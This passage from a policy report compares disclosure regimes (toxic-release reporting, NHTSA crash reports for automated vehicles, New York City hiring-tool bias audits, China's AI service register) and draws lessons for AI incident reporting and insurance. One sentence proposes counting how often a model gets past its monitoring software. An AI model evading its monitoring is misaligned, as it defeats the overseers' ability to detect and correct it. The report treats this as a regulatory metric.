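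Bui's work on refineries suggests that toxic releases fell partly because other regulators reacted to the register. Refineries reduced their releases between 1987 and 1995 while producing about 9% more, and she found no sign that they had switched to unlisted chemicals. Some states had responded to the register by setting targets to cut the listed chemicals by 10% to 70%. After a state adopted a target, its refineries released between 10 and 14 fewer pounds a year for each barrel of daily capacity than other refineries. The average for all refineries over the period was just under 9 pounds.

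Refineries in states that added only more reporting, advice or grants were no cleaner than those in states that relied on the federal register alone. The states with targets also started with much dirtier refineries, which had more room to improve. Bui allowed for this, but the effect is hard to remove completely.

Rules on ordinary air pollution helped too. Refineries had lower toxic releases in counties that faced stricter rules for failing federal air-quality standards. Equipment that controls sulphur or soot may also catch some of the chemicals on the TRI list.

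Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, gives the register much more credit than Bui does, for a large voluntary decrease in toxic releases beyond what the law required. Bui's account is more convincing for refineries, because she could compare states that had different rules but reported to the same federal register. It also suggests that New York's staff could be the most important readers of AI disclosures, if they can impose requirements based on what they read.

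### House prices near the plants

People who live beside a factory have more reason to read about its chemicals than most shareholders do. If they dislike what they learn, buyers should offer less for nearby houses.

Bui and Mayer tested whether house prices reacted to the register in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes (postal areas), using price indexes based on repeat sales of the same houses. In the year after the register first published its data, prices fell by an extra 0.095% where plants had reported about 408,000 more pounds of releases, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Later declines in reported releases had no clear effect either. Across their tests, Bui and Mayer could rule out that a large decline raised prices by more than 0.5%, or $1,000 on a $200,000 house. Prices reacted no differently in areas where more people read newspapers.

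By following changes in house prices, Bui and Mayer avoided most of the bias in a simple comparison of places. That comparison would have given a different answer, because in 1990 ZIP codes with 10% higher releases had house prices about 0.14% lower. But polluting plants tend to be in poorer, more industrial areas, where houses would be cheaper anyway.

Mastromonaco's *Do environmental right-to-know laws affect markets?* (2015) used a change in the filing rules and found a much larger effect. In 2001 the EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead from 10,000 pounds, or 25,000 for some plants, to 100 pounds, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Environmental Defense Praises EPA's Lead Reporting Standards*. Plants that had been operating for years then appeared in the register, and house prices within about a mile of them fell by up to 11%, or $22,000 on the same $200,000 house.

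Both results could be right. If a ZIP code had 5,000 houses and only 200 were within a mile of the plant, an 11% fall in the price of those 200 would lower the area's average by 0.44%. Bui and Mayer could have missed a fall that small, and they acknowledged that the effect might be larger in a smaller neighbourhood.

Another difference is that Bui and Mayer mainly tested whether people responded to the number of pounds released, while Mastromonaco tested whether they responded to a plant being added to the register. Few home buyers could say whether 50,000 pounds of a solvent is a lot, but most would understand that a factory near their home handles lead.

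Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari (2003), in *Information Regulation*, also found that distance mattered. They studied 40,863 house sales around Philadelphia in the year before and the year after the register's data were first released, and measured pollution in quarter-mile rings around each house. Plants more than a mile away had no detectable effect on prices. Buyers seemed to change their view of plants at a moderate distance but not of those within a quarter-mile, perhaps because people living that close already knew what was there.

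Their evidence that the register caused this is weaker than Mastromonaco's. Their main model, which allows for the general trend, shows prices about 0.5% lower after the release, but many other things could move prices by that much. They warn against reading their estimates as the register's effect on house values.

Even a large fall in house prices may put little pressure on the polluter, because the neighbours bear the loss. The factory might even benefit if it wants cheaper land to expand. Bui and Mayer found no sign that releases fell more in places with more graduates, registered voters or newspaper readers, where residents might find it easier to organise. AI developers face more pressure from their customers, who can buy from a rival. But someone injured by another person's use of a model is in much the same position as the factory's neighbours.

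### Missing plants and estimated pounds

Readers can't tell whether a ZIP code with no TRI reports has no toxic releases or has plants that are too small to file, fall below the reporting threshold or are breaking the law by not reporting. In most of the resolved lawsuits connected with the register up to 1996, communities sued over plants' failure to report rather than over the pollution itself.

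The lead rule shows how much a reporting threshold can leave out. Until 2001, a plant using 9,000 pounds of lead a year could stay out of the register. The threshold then fell to 100 pounds, putting the same plant at ninety times the threshold without any change in its lead use. AI laws that use computing power as their threshold have a similar weakness if smaller models become more dangerous.

The companies report the quantities themselves. Bui says the public basically can't verify them and the government would find it extremely hard to check them. There was no quality assurance before the reports for 1996, and the later surveys covered only about fifty plants. Companies kept revising old figures, and Bui found wrong addresses, wrong parent companies and a few totals smaller than the sum of their parts. Bui and Mayer saw no systematic over-reporting or under-reporting, but a bank interested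 in one factory could still get a wrong figure.

An air monitor beside the factory could help check the company's reports. If the company reported releasing half as much benzene as last year, the monitor should generally detect less benzene in the air. But wind, traffic and neighbouring plants also affect the reading, and the monitor would miss anything the factory put into a river.

### Pounds are not risk

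Newspapers could easily rank polluters because every plant reported its releases in pounds. A plant that released 500,000 pounds of acetone would rank above one that released 2,000 pounds of arsenic, although the arsenic could be much more dangerous. The EPA didn't mark which chemicals caused cancer or reproductive harm until the mid-1990s.

Bui and Mayer's figures show that a total can be misleading. The percentages in this table come from their yearly amounts, which are in millions of pounds.

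| Releases | 1987 | 1988 | 1992 | Change since 1987 | Change since 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all chemicals | 16,314 | 5,677 | 3,319 | −80% | −42% |
| Massachusetts, all chemicals | 50.0 | 31.8 | 15.4 | −69% | −51% |
| Massachusetts, known to cause cancer | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.2 | −60% | −53% |
| Massachusetts, known to harm development or reproduction | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.60 | −19% | +36% |

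The register could be credited with an 80% fall in national releases if the count starts in 1987, but only half that if it starts in 1988. Bui reports that the 1987 data are widely regarded as unreliable. In Massachusetts, total releases fell by half after 1988, while releases of chemicals known to harm development or reproduction rose by a third. The state also lost almost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 1992, so some of the decline in total releases probably came from factories making less or closing.

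Doshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in large companies, which reduced their total emissions without significantly reducing the particularly harmful ones. A company that wants to get off the newspaper's list of top polluters has an incentive to start with the emissions that are heaviest and cheapest to cut.

The rankings were still useful. Residents who would never have searched a database could learn from one page of a newspaper that a plant near them was among the worst in the country. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari report that by 2000 the EPA had documented more than forty cases of people using right-to-know information to improve the environment. Better rankings would have weighted each release by the chemical's danger and the number of people nearby, but then readers would have had to trust whoever chose the weights.

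### What a lender could use

A bank that accepts a factory as security for a loan should care about its chemicals, because contaminated land can be worth much less than the bank expected. An insurer covering pollution claims has a similar interest. The share-price and housing studies didn't cover loans or insurance premiums, so they don't show whether banks and insurers search the register.

The register could help a lender choose which sites to inspect, since a loan officer can look up an address and see which chemicals the plant has reported. But it can't replace a soil test or show that a site is clean. A factory that leaked solvent for thirty years and closed in 1980 would have no entry, and neither would a metal workshop with nine employees.

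### Common units and prose

Plants report their releases in pounds, so a regulator can add up the releases and demand a reduction. In one voluntary programme, companies promised to cut certain chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. The state targets that seem to have worked on refineries also depended on having a measured quantity to reduce.

A frontier AI framework doesn't give a regulator a comparable number. New York can ask a developer to explain its safety thresholds, but it can't order the developer to reduce the risk in its framework by a third. A newspaper can't add two frameworks together or print a list of the ten most dangerous. Scorecards such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index do produce a number, but it measures only openness.

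Some parts of AI safety could be counted, such as how often a model gets past its monitoring software. The regulator would have to define an incident and require every developer to look for incidents the same way. Otherwise, a developer that searched carefully and found forty incidents would look worse than one that barely searched and found three.

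## Crash reports for automated vehicles and what insurers use instead

Companies that make or run automated vehicles already report incidents to an American regulator under a common definition, and the regulator publishes most of the reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which polices safety defects in cars, has required these reports since June 2021 under its *Standing General Order 2021-01*. It didn't need a new law because the vehicle safety act already let it order companies to file reports.

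The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, like the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver has to keep watching the road.

NHTSA also decides who must file. FreightWaves' *Questioning new federal crash data requirements* reports that the first version of the requirements named 108 companies. If a company is missing from the crash data, a reader can check whether it was one of those required to file, but a company's absence from New York's AI list could have several explanations.

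### What companies must report

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, a crash counts for reporting if the system was in use at any time in the thirty seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting by having the car hand control back to the driver just before impact.

Companies have five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must also send monthly reports of other crashes involving these systems that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, and of those that caused less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

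The duty to report a crash starts when the company hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. New York's AI law gives developers more discretion, because they are the first to judge whether an incident qualifies.

NHTSA's penalties are also larger. A company that files late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, the fine for a single violation would exceed New York's $1 million maximum for a first AI violation after 36 days.

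### How the order has changed

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The latest amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, introduced the $1,000 threshold and generally lets one company report a crash on behalf of everyone involved.

It also ended the rule that companies had to file every month even if they had nothing to report. This reduced paperwork, but when a company files nothing, readers can no longer tell whether it checked and found no crashes or forgot to file.

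The number of reported crashes could fall after June 2025 just because minor ones no longer count. NHTSA keeps the older data in a separate archive, which makes it harder to mix the two periods by accident, but a newspaper could still present the drop as a safety improvement.

The current order will expire in April 2028, three years after its issue, unless NHTSA renews it. In 2026 the agency proposed collecting the reports for another three years. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, supported the proposal in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund, told NHTSA that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles. Insurers' researchers are therefore interested in the filings, but this doesn't show that any insurer has used them to set a premium.

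### What the public can see

Anyone can download the reports as spreadsheets, which NHTSA updates monthly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the reports include the company's name, the car's make and model, the month of the crash, the type of road and what the car hit. Each report also has a narrative in which the company describes what happened.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep only three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. A company must mark the exact words in the narrative that it wants to withhold, and justify the request. NHTSA keeps the information out of the public file while its chief counsel decides on the request.

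NHTSA's reason for publishing the rest is that police records and its own crash databases already make this kind of information widely available.

A missing narrative can be a serious problem for an insurer. The other fields might show that a van and a driverless taxi collided at a junction, damaging the taxi's rear bumper. The insurer would still want to know whether the taxi was waiting at a red light or had braked hard for no reason, since that could decide who pays.

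### Why a count of crashes misleads

Suppose two fleets each report 20 crashes in a year. The first drove 2 million miles and the second drove 20 million.

*crash rate = crashes ÷ miles driven*

Suppose two companies each report 20 crashes, but one fleet drove 2 million miles and the other drove 20 million. The first fleet had 10 crashes per million miles and the second had 1, but NHTSA's files would list 20 crashes for each company. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or even how many vehicles they have, and NHTSA warns readers that it hasn't adjusted the counts for either.

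Insurers call miles driven "exposure", the amount of activity that could have led to a loss. Without mileage figures, a company can look better in the data by driving less, and one that expands will usually look worse even if its cars become safer.

The number of crashes can also be wrong. A company may file several updates to its first report, and two companies may both report a crash if they have different information about it. NHTSA gives reports of the same incident a shared number, but that number may be missing or wrong if the companies entered the details badly. If five of the second fleet's 20 reports were duplicates, its actual crash rate would be 0.75 per million miles.

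The most serious bias affects Level 2 systems, which are mostly in privately owned cars. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Suppose two carmakers' systems were each in use during 100 reportable crashes, and the first carmaker learned of 90 and the second of 15. The first carmaker's system would appear six times as dangerous because its cars have better communications. Dividing by miles driven wouldn't correct this, because the second carmaker's count would still omit 85 crashes.

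Driverless taxis have many sensors and their operators monitor them closely, so their crash counts should be more complete. This makes comparing two taxi companies more reliable than comparing two carmakers, if the mileage is available.

### The Swiss Re and Waymo study

Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), used third-party liability claims instead of the public crash reports. In these claims, someone outside Waymo asks it to pay for an injury or damaged property. They divided the number of claims by the miles Waymo's cars had driven.

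Waymo and Swiss Re's first study, in 2023, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims with those against human drivers of private cars, adjusted for mileage and ZIP code. This baseline came from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles between 2016 and 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers.

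A rate of 0.78 over 3.8 million miles is only three claims. One more would have reduced the improvement from 76% to 68%.

In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced a second study, covering 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It added a comparison with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. This comparison is a stricter test because some of Waymo's advantage over the average driver could come from that driver's older car.

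| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Reduction against all human-driven cars | Reduction against the latest human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% | 90% |

These percentages imply that average human drivers would have caused about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. With only two injury claims, the estimated reduction in injury claims is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 99%, assuming that claims occur independently and the human figure is exact. Chance could easily explain the difference between 92% and 85%, but not the whole reduction.

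The figure for human drivers isn't exact, though. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, pointed out that the first study's estimate of how far insured people drove each year could be wrong. If they drove 20% further, their property claims would fall from 3.26 to 2.72 per million miles, and Waymo's improvement would fall from 76% to 71%, which would barely change the conclusion. Private drivers also make trips outside their own ZIP codes, so they may not have driven on the same mix of roads as Waymo's cars.

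The companies had an interest in the result. Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage data, and Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance, co-wrote the second study. She told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than responsibility. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation from NHTSA's files, which don't include claims or mileage.

Claims are much more useful to an insurer than crash reports, because claims are what it has to pay. If a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo, NHTSA's file may include the crash, but the speeding driver's insurer, rather than Waymo's, will usually pay for it.

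### Adding mileage to the public reports

Researchers can use the public reports if a company publishes its mileage elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) did this for Waymo. It compared 648 crashes from NHTSA's files for June 2025 to April 2026 with an estimated 116 million miles, using only the latest report of each crash.

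| City | Reported crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 39% | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 46% | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 32% | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12% | 6.1 |

Phoenix had nearly twice as many crashes as Austin but less than a third of Austin's crash rate, so ranking the two cities by number of reports would put them in the wrong order.

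The last two columns show how an insurer might deal with a short record. Insurers use a method called credibility, which blends a city's own rate with the average for all the cities:

*blended rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate*

*Z = miles ÷ (miles + K)*

K is larger when each city's record is noisy and smaller when the cities really differ. Jang's weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record gets half the weight only after Waymo has driven 56 million miles there. Austin has far fewer, so the formula gives its high rate a weight of 12% and the average of 5.6 the other 88%, which brings Austin's estimate down to 6.1. The record of a new city with a million miles would get a weight of less than 2%.

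Jang's paper is a single-author preprint. Waymo supplied both the crash counts and the mileage used to calculate its crash rate. The law required it to report the crashes, but it published the mileage voluntarily. NHTSA can fine a company for a false crash report, but the order doesn't cover mileage on a company's website. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, its crash rate would look about 9% lower than it was.

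The city figures are less certain than the total. Waymo's published milestones didn't include the miles driven in each city during this period, so Jang split the total among the cities according to their shares of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025. If Austin's service was growing faster than the others, it probably drove more than the 7.3 million miles assigned to it. If it drove twice that many, its rate would be about 5, which is below the average.

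Jang also forecast crash rates for three cities outside the study, with central estimates of 0.7 per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston. These look much too low, given that the lowest rate among the four cities in the study was 2.9, in Phoenix. The forecasts seem to leave out the effect the model assigns to the software label that appears on about 99% of the crash records. An insurer should be very cautious about using them, especially because the 95% range for Miami runs from 0.05 to 11.3.

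The gap between crashes and claims is the more useful result for an insurer. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo had 11 claims over 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million miles. Jang's crash rate is 5.6 per million miles, about thirteen times as high. The two figures cover different periods, so the true ratio could differ, but Jang warns insurers not to treat a reported crash as a claim.

Suppose the average claim costs $20,000 (an invented figure). At 0.43 claims per million miles, the insurer should expect to pay $8,600 per million miles. If it used the crash rate by mistake, it would expect to pay about $112,000, and a competitor with access to the claims could easily offer a lower price.

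### How the regulator has used the reports

NHTSA can learn a lot from crash reports that would be nearly useless to insurers for setting premiums. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, after finding four reports of crashes that happened when conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

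Four similar crashes were a good reason for NHTSA to ask whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond safely. They can't establish a crash rate for 2.4 million cars, particularly when nobody has reported how far those cars drove in fog. The agency could also read any parts of the crash narratives that Tesla had withheld from the public, and demand more information from the company.

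This is clear evidence that a regulator read incident filings and acted on them, but weaker evidence that the filings made anyone safer, because an investigation can close without finding a defect. NHTSA might have heard about some of the crashes from police or newspapers, but finding similar cases would have taken longer without the reports.

The order misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. A company wouldn't have to report a car that blocked an ambulance without hitting anything, so NHTSA probably learned of many of these cases some other way.

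The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Mishaps prompted this work too, but officials could have learned about them from the crash filings or from other sources.

### What an AI insurer would need

An insurer's basic calculation is simple:

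*expected cost = exposure × claims per unit of exposure × average cost of a claim*

The state AI laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, a category mostly limited to deaths, injuries and certain dangerous losses of control. They don't require developers to report how much people used the model or how much money an incident cost, so an insurer couldn't calculate a premium from the incident reports even if New York published all of them. An insurer needs usage and loss figures to sell AI cover, though not to exclude AI from its policies.

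Exposure is harder to define for AI than for cars. Miles driven on different city streets are reasonably similar, but requests to a model can range from writing a birthday poem to transferring a million dollars.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose two developers each have six incidents in a year. The first handles 3 billion requests, and its agents work for 1 million hours. The second handles 1 billion requests, and its agents work for 6 million hours. The first has 2 incidents per billion requests and the second has 6, so the first looks three times as safe. But the first has 6 incidents per million agent hours and the second has 1, so by that measure the first looks six times as dangerous.

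The right measure depends on what the policy covers. An insurer covering bad advice from a chatbot would probably prefer to count requests, while one covering agents that change records or make payments would prefer to count hours of work or actions. Developers could report a few of these figures separately. They may object that usage is a trade secret, but a regulator could publish it in broad bands, which would still be enough to calculate a rough rate.

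A regulator that relies on developers to volunteer their mileage will mostly get figures from those with good results. Waymo publishes its mileage, which makes its crash record look much better than the number of crashes alone does. A company with the same number of crashes and a tenth of the miles would have a strong reason to withhold its mileage.

AI losses would also need a lower reporting threshold. NHTSA collects reports of even those crashes that cause just over $1,000 of damage, so Jang had 648 crashes to study from one company in less than a year. If the order covered only disasters, there would be almost no crashes to count. An AI insurer needs reports of ordinary losses, such as a wrong refund or a deleted customer file, because they are frequent enough to price.

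If each insurer collected these figures from its own policyholders instead, it might see very few losses for any one model. Swiss Re compared Waymo's record with data from 125 billion miles of human driving, but no insurer has a similar baseline for office work or medical advice.

AI developers also replace their models often. In Jang's data, nearly all the crashes had the same software label, even though Waymo may have changed the software many times under that label. If an insurer of AI systems kept a separate record for each new model, it would start again with almost no exposure every few months. Combining the records of old and new models would give it enough data to set a price, but part of that price would depend on a model nobody uses any more.

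## Hiring-tool audits in New York City and China's register of AI services

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that score, rank or sort people applying for jobs or promotions. Since July 2023, an employer that uses one has had to get an independent auditor to test it every year for racial and gender bias, post the results on its own website and tell applicants about the tool. American reports of driverless-car crashes are on one government website, but no public body keeps a central copy of these audits or of California's frontier AI frameworks.

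In China, by contrast, companies that offer generative AI to the public must file with the authorities, which publish lists of the services that have filed. Anyone can look up a service by name, but the lists contain almost nothing about safety.

### What a bias audit measures

The auditor works out how often the tool advances people from each group, then compares the groups:

*impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group*

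If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 could comply by posting it, but doing so would give useful evidence to any rejected applicant who wanted to sue.

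### A search of 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits as if they were applying for jobs. Wright and colleagues, who report the study in *Null Compliance* (2024), trained the students for an hour and picked 391 employers at random from a list of 511. Most employers on the list had recently hired Cornell graduates or were popular for internships, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

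The students had up to thirty minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice to applicants, and the researchers removed the mistaken entries. Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

The study found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The study found two of the audits only because employers answered the emails.

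Each student searched for about four employers, so the whole exercise took up to 310 hours, or roughly 17 hours for each audit. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages when looking for an audit, often without success. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits actually were. Employers had mixed the audits with privacy notices, diversity statements and financial reports.

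The audits were little use to the students who did find them. Most were PDFs full of ratios, and none explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the ratios wouldn't know whether the employer's human recruiters were more biased than the software.

The number of audits has grown slowly since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit report that employers or software vendors had made public by early November 2024, sixteen months after the law took effect, and found 44.

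### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

Under Local Law 144, each employer decides whether the law covers its own tool. A tool is covered if the employer relies only on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Wright and colleagues therefore don't conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law.

For example, two banks might use the same program to score job applications. The first gives the program's score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and references 20%. The second gives the score and the interview 35% each and references 30%. Only the first bank needs an audit, because the second gives the score no more weight than the interview. Applicants can't see these weights, so the only difference visible to them is that the first bank has posted an audit.

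The employer may instead not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or got a bad result and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that have complied but can't identify those that haven't.

The students did not know how many employers used a tool that the law covers, and they could not have found out by searching longer. If all 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, only 5% posted the required audit. If one in five did, the compliance rate was 26% (14 of about 53). If only the 14 that posted audits did, the rate was 100%.

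Only 26 employers answered the emails, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. They may well have been right, but outsiders couldn't check. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

### Why employers might hide a bad audit

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail that rule. Several auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took its audit down before the search began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

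Employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or up to $547,500 over a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise an employer to risk the fine, especially if the city rarely imposes one.

City rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and auditors omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people. The rule has good statistical grounds, since a ratio based on six people means very little, but a group that an employer almost never hires may never appear in its published audits.

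A change in federal policy may soon show how much the fear of lawsuits discourages employers from publishing bad audits. In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, moved to withdraw parts of its guidance on hiring tests. These probably include the section on spotting unequal results, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). If employers mainly feared federal regulators, they should become more willing to publish bad audits. But the effect will probably be small, because applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act.

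### What the state comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller found it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

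The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The department received very few complaints and hadn't tried to find out why. It told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but with so few complaints it would see none even if violations were widespread.

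The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, including doubts about the data and the auditors' independence.

The department found those 32 companies in publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. This is good evidence that a regulator will use a central collection of filings, even one made by students. But the collection included only companies that had already posted an audit, which were the employers that had made the most effort to comply, so the department could use it to find bad audits but not missing ones.

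Wright and colleagues claim that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the comptroller thinks the department has that power and rarely uses it, according to Timko and Schmidt. If the comptroller is right, the department could resolve many of the doubtful cases by asking large employers what software they use and how much weight they give it.

The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and closer reviews of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the recommendation most likely to reveal employers that had not posted a required audit.

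### Changes in 2026

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money, more staff and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department contacts them. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

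The city has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). None of this gives the public a list of employers that use the tools. In June, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still cited the enforcement gaps the comptroller had found. It's too early to know whether the city will now contact employers that have posted nothing.

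The law may have done some good even if applicants never read the audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. The law gave it a reason to reconsider the software. Dropping the tools could help or hurt applicants, depending on how biased the employer's recruiters are.

### How companies get onto China's register

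In China, a company must file if it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It applies through its local cyberspace office (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes the names of services that have completed the process.

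A business that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers the app with local regulators under a separate procedure. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the regulator's totals up to the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert summarises the regulator's notices for the first four months of 2026.

| Period | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
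|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| **Total** | **868** | **530** |

The first row and the totals were calculated by adding and subtracting the regulator's figures, assuming that no service has left the list. The register has grown since April. In July the regulator announced that seven services that run on mobile phones had completed their filings, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

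A public entry in China's register lists the service, the company behind it, and the place, date and number of the filing. The company also gives the authorities a safety assessment and supporting materials, such as its test questions, but the authorities don't publish them. An insurer comparing two entries could see that both companies had filed, but not which one had done better in the tests or in what areas.

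The filing also concerns a different sort of safety from the American frontier laws. China decides who must file by the service's influence on the public, while the American laws start with the computing power used to train the model. A small chatbot with a big audience might have to file in China but be far below the American threshold. A very powerful model that a company used only internally wouldn't normally appear on the Chinese list.

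Local officials use the list mainly to advertise. In January 2026, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the city had more than 200 registered models, or 30% of the national total, and 147 registered apps, for a combined share of 35%. That share seems too high, because 147 is only 34% of the 435 apps registered nationwide by the end of 2025, and a combined share can't be larger than both of its parts. Beijing may have counted on a different date. Still, a reader can check the claim against the national figures, which nobody could do with a claim about the share of New York employers that comply with Local Law 144.

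### Who has to check the register

Businesses that build on a model have a strong reason to check whether it's on the list. The local registration procedure is for apps that use a filed model, so a developer that chose an unfiled one might have no straightforward way to register its app. Chinese regulators also tell developers to display the name and filing number of the model they use, somewhere prominent or on the product's details page. Customers can then check the number against the official list.

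App stores also have a duty to check, at least on paper. China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require them to verify an app's safety assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. The rules cover text generation as well as faked videos, as 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI law from the law firm Han Kun. The rules therefore apply to chatbots. A company that uses a model only for its own staff doesn't seem to have a similar duty to check it.

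It's much harder to tell how well the checks work, because there don't seem to be any public figures on how many apps the stores have rejected for lack of a filing. The regulator does announce results from its wider campaigns. In the first phase of one in 2026, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree. That is about ten times the number of services and apps on the lists in April. But the total may include both products that never filed and products that filed properly and then produced banned content, and it isn't broken down.

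A missing public record is stronger evidence of a violation in China than in New York City, because outsiders can see most of the facts that determine whether a company in China must file. If anyone can download a chatbot and its maker isn't on any list, there is a good chance that the maker has broken the rules. However, the app may have a different name from the listed model, or its maker may argue that it can't influence public opinion. Even so, a regulator in China could investigate with much more confidence than the department in New York can when it can't find an audit.

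### Whether compulsory checks become box-ticking

A duty to consult a register could easily become a pointless routine. An app store employee types in a filing number, sees a match and approves the app. They never see the safety assessment and have no reason to wonder whether the app is safe. British banks that must check company ownership have their own documents to compare with the register, but an app store has no comparable documents on safety.

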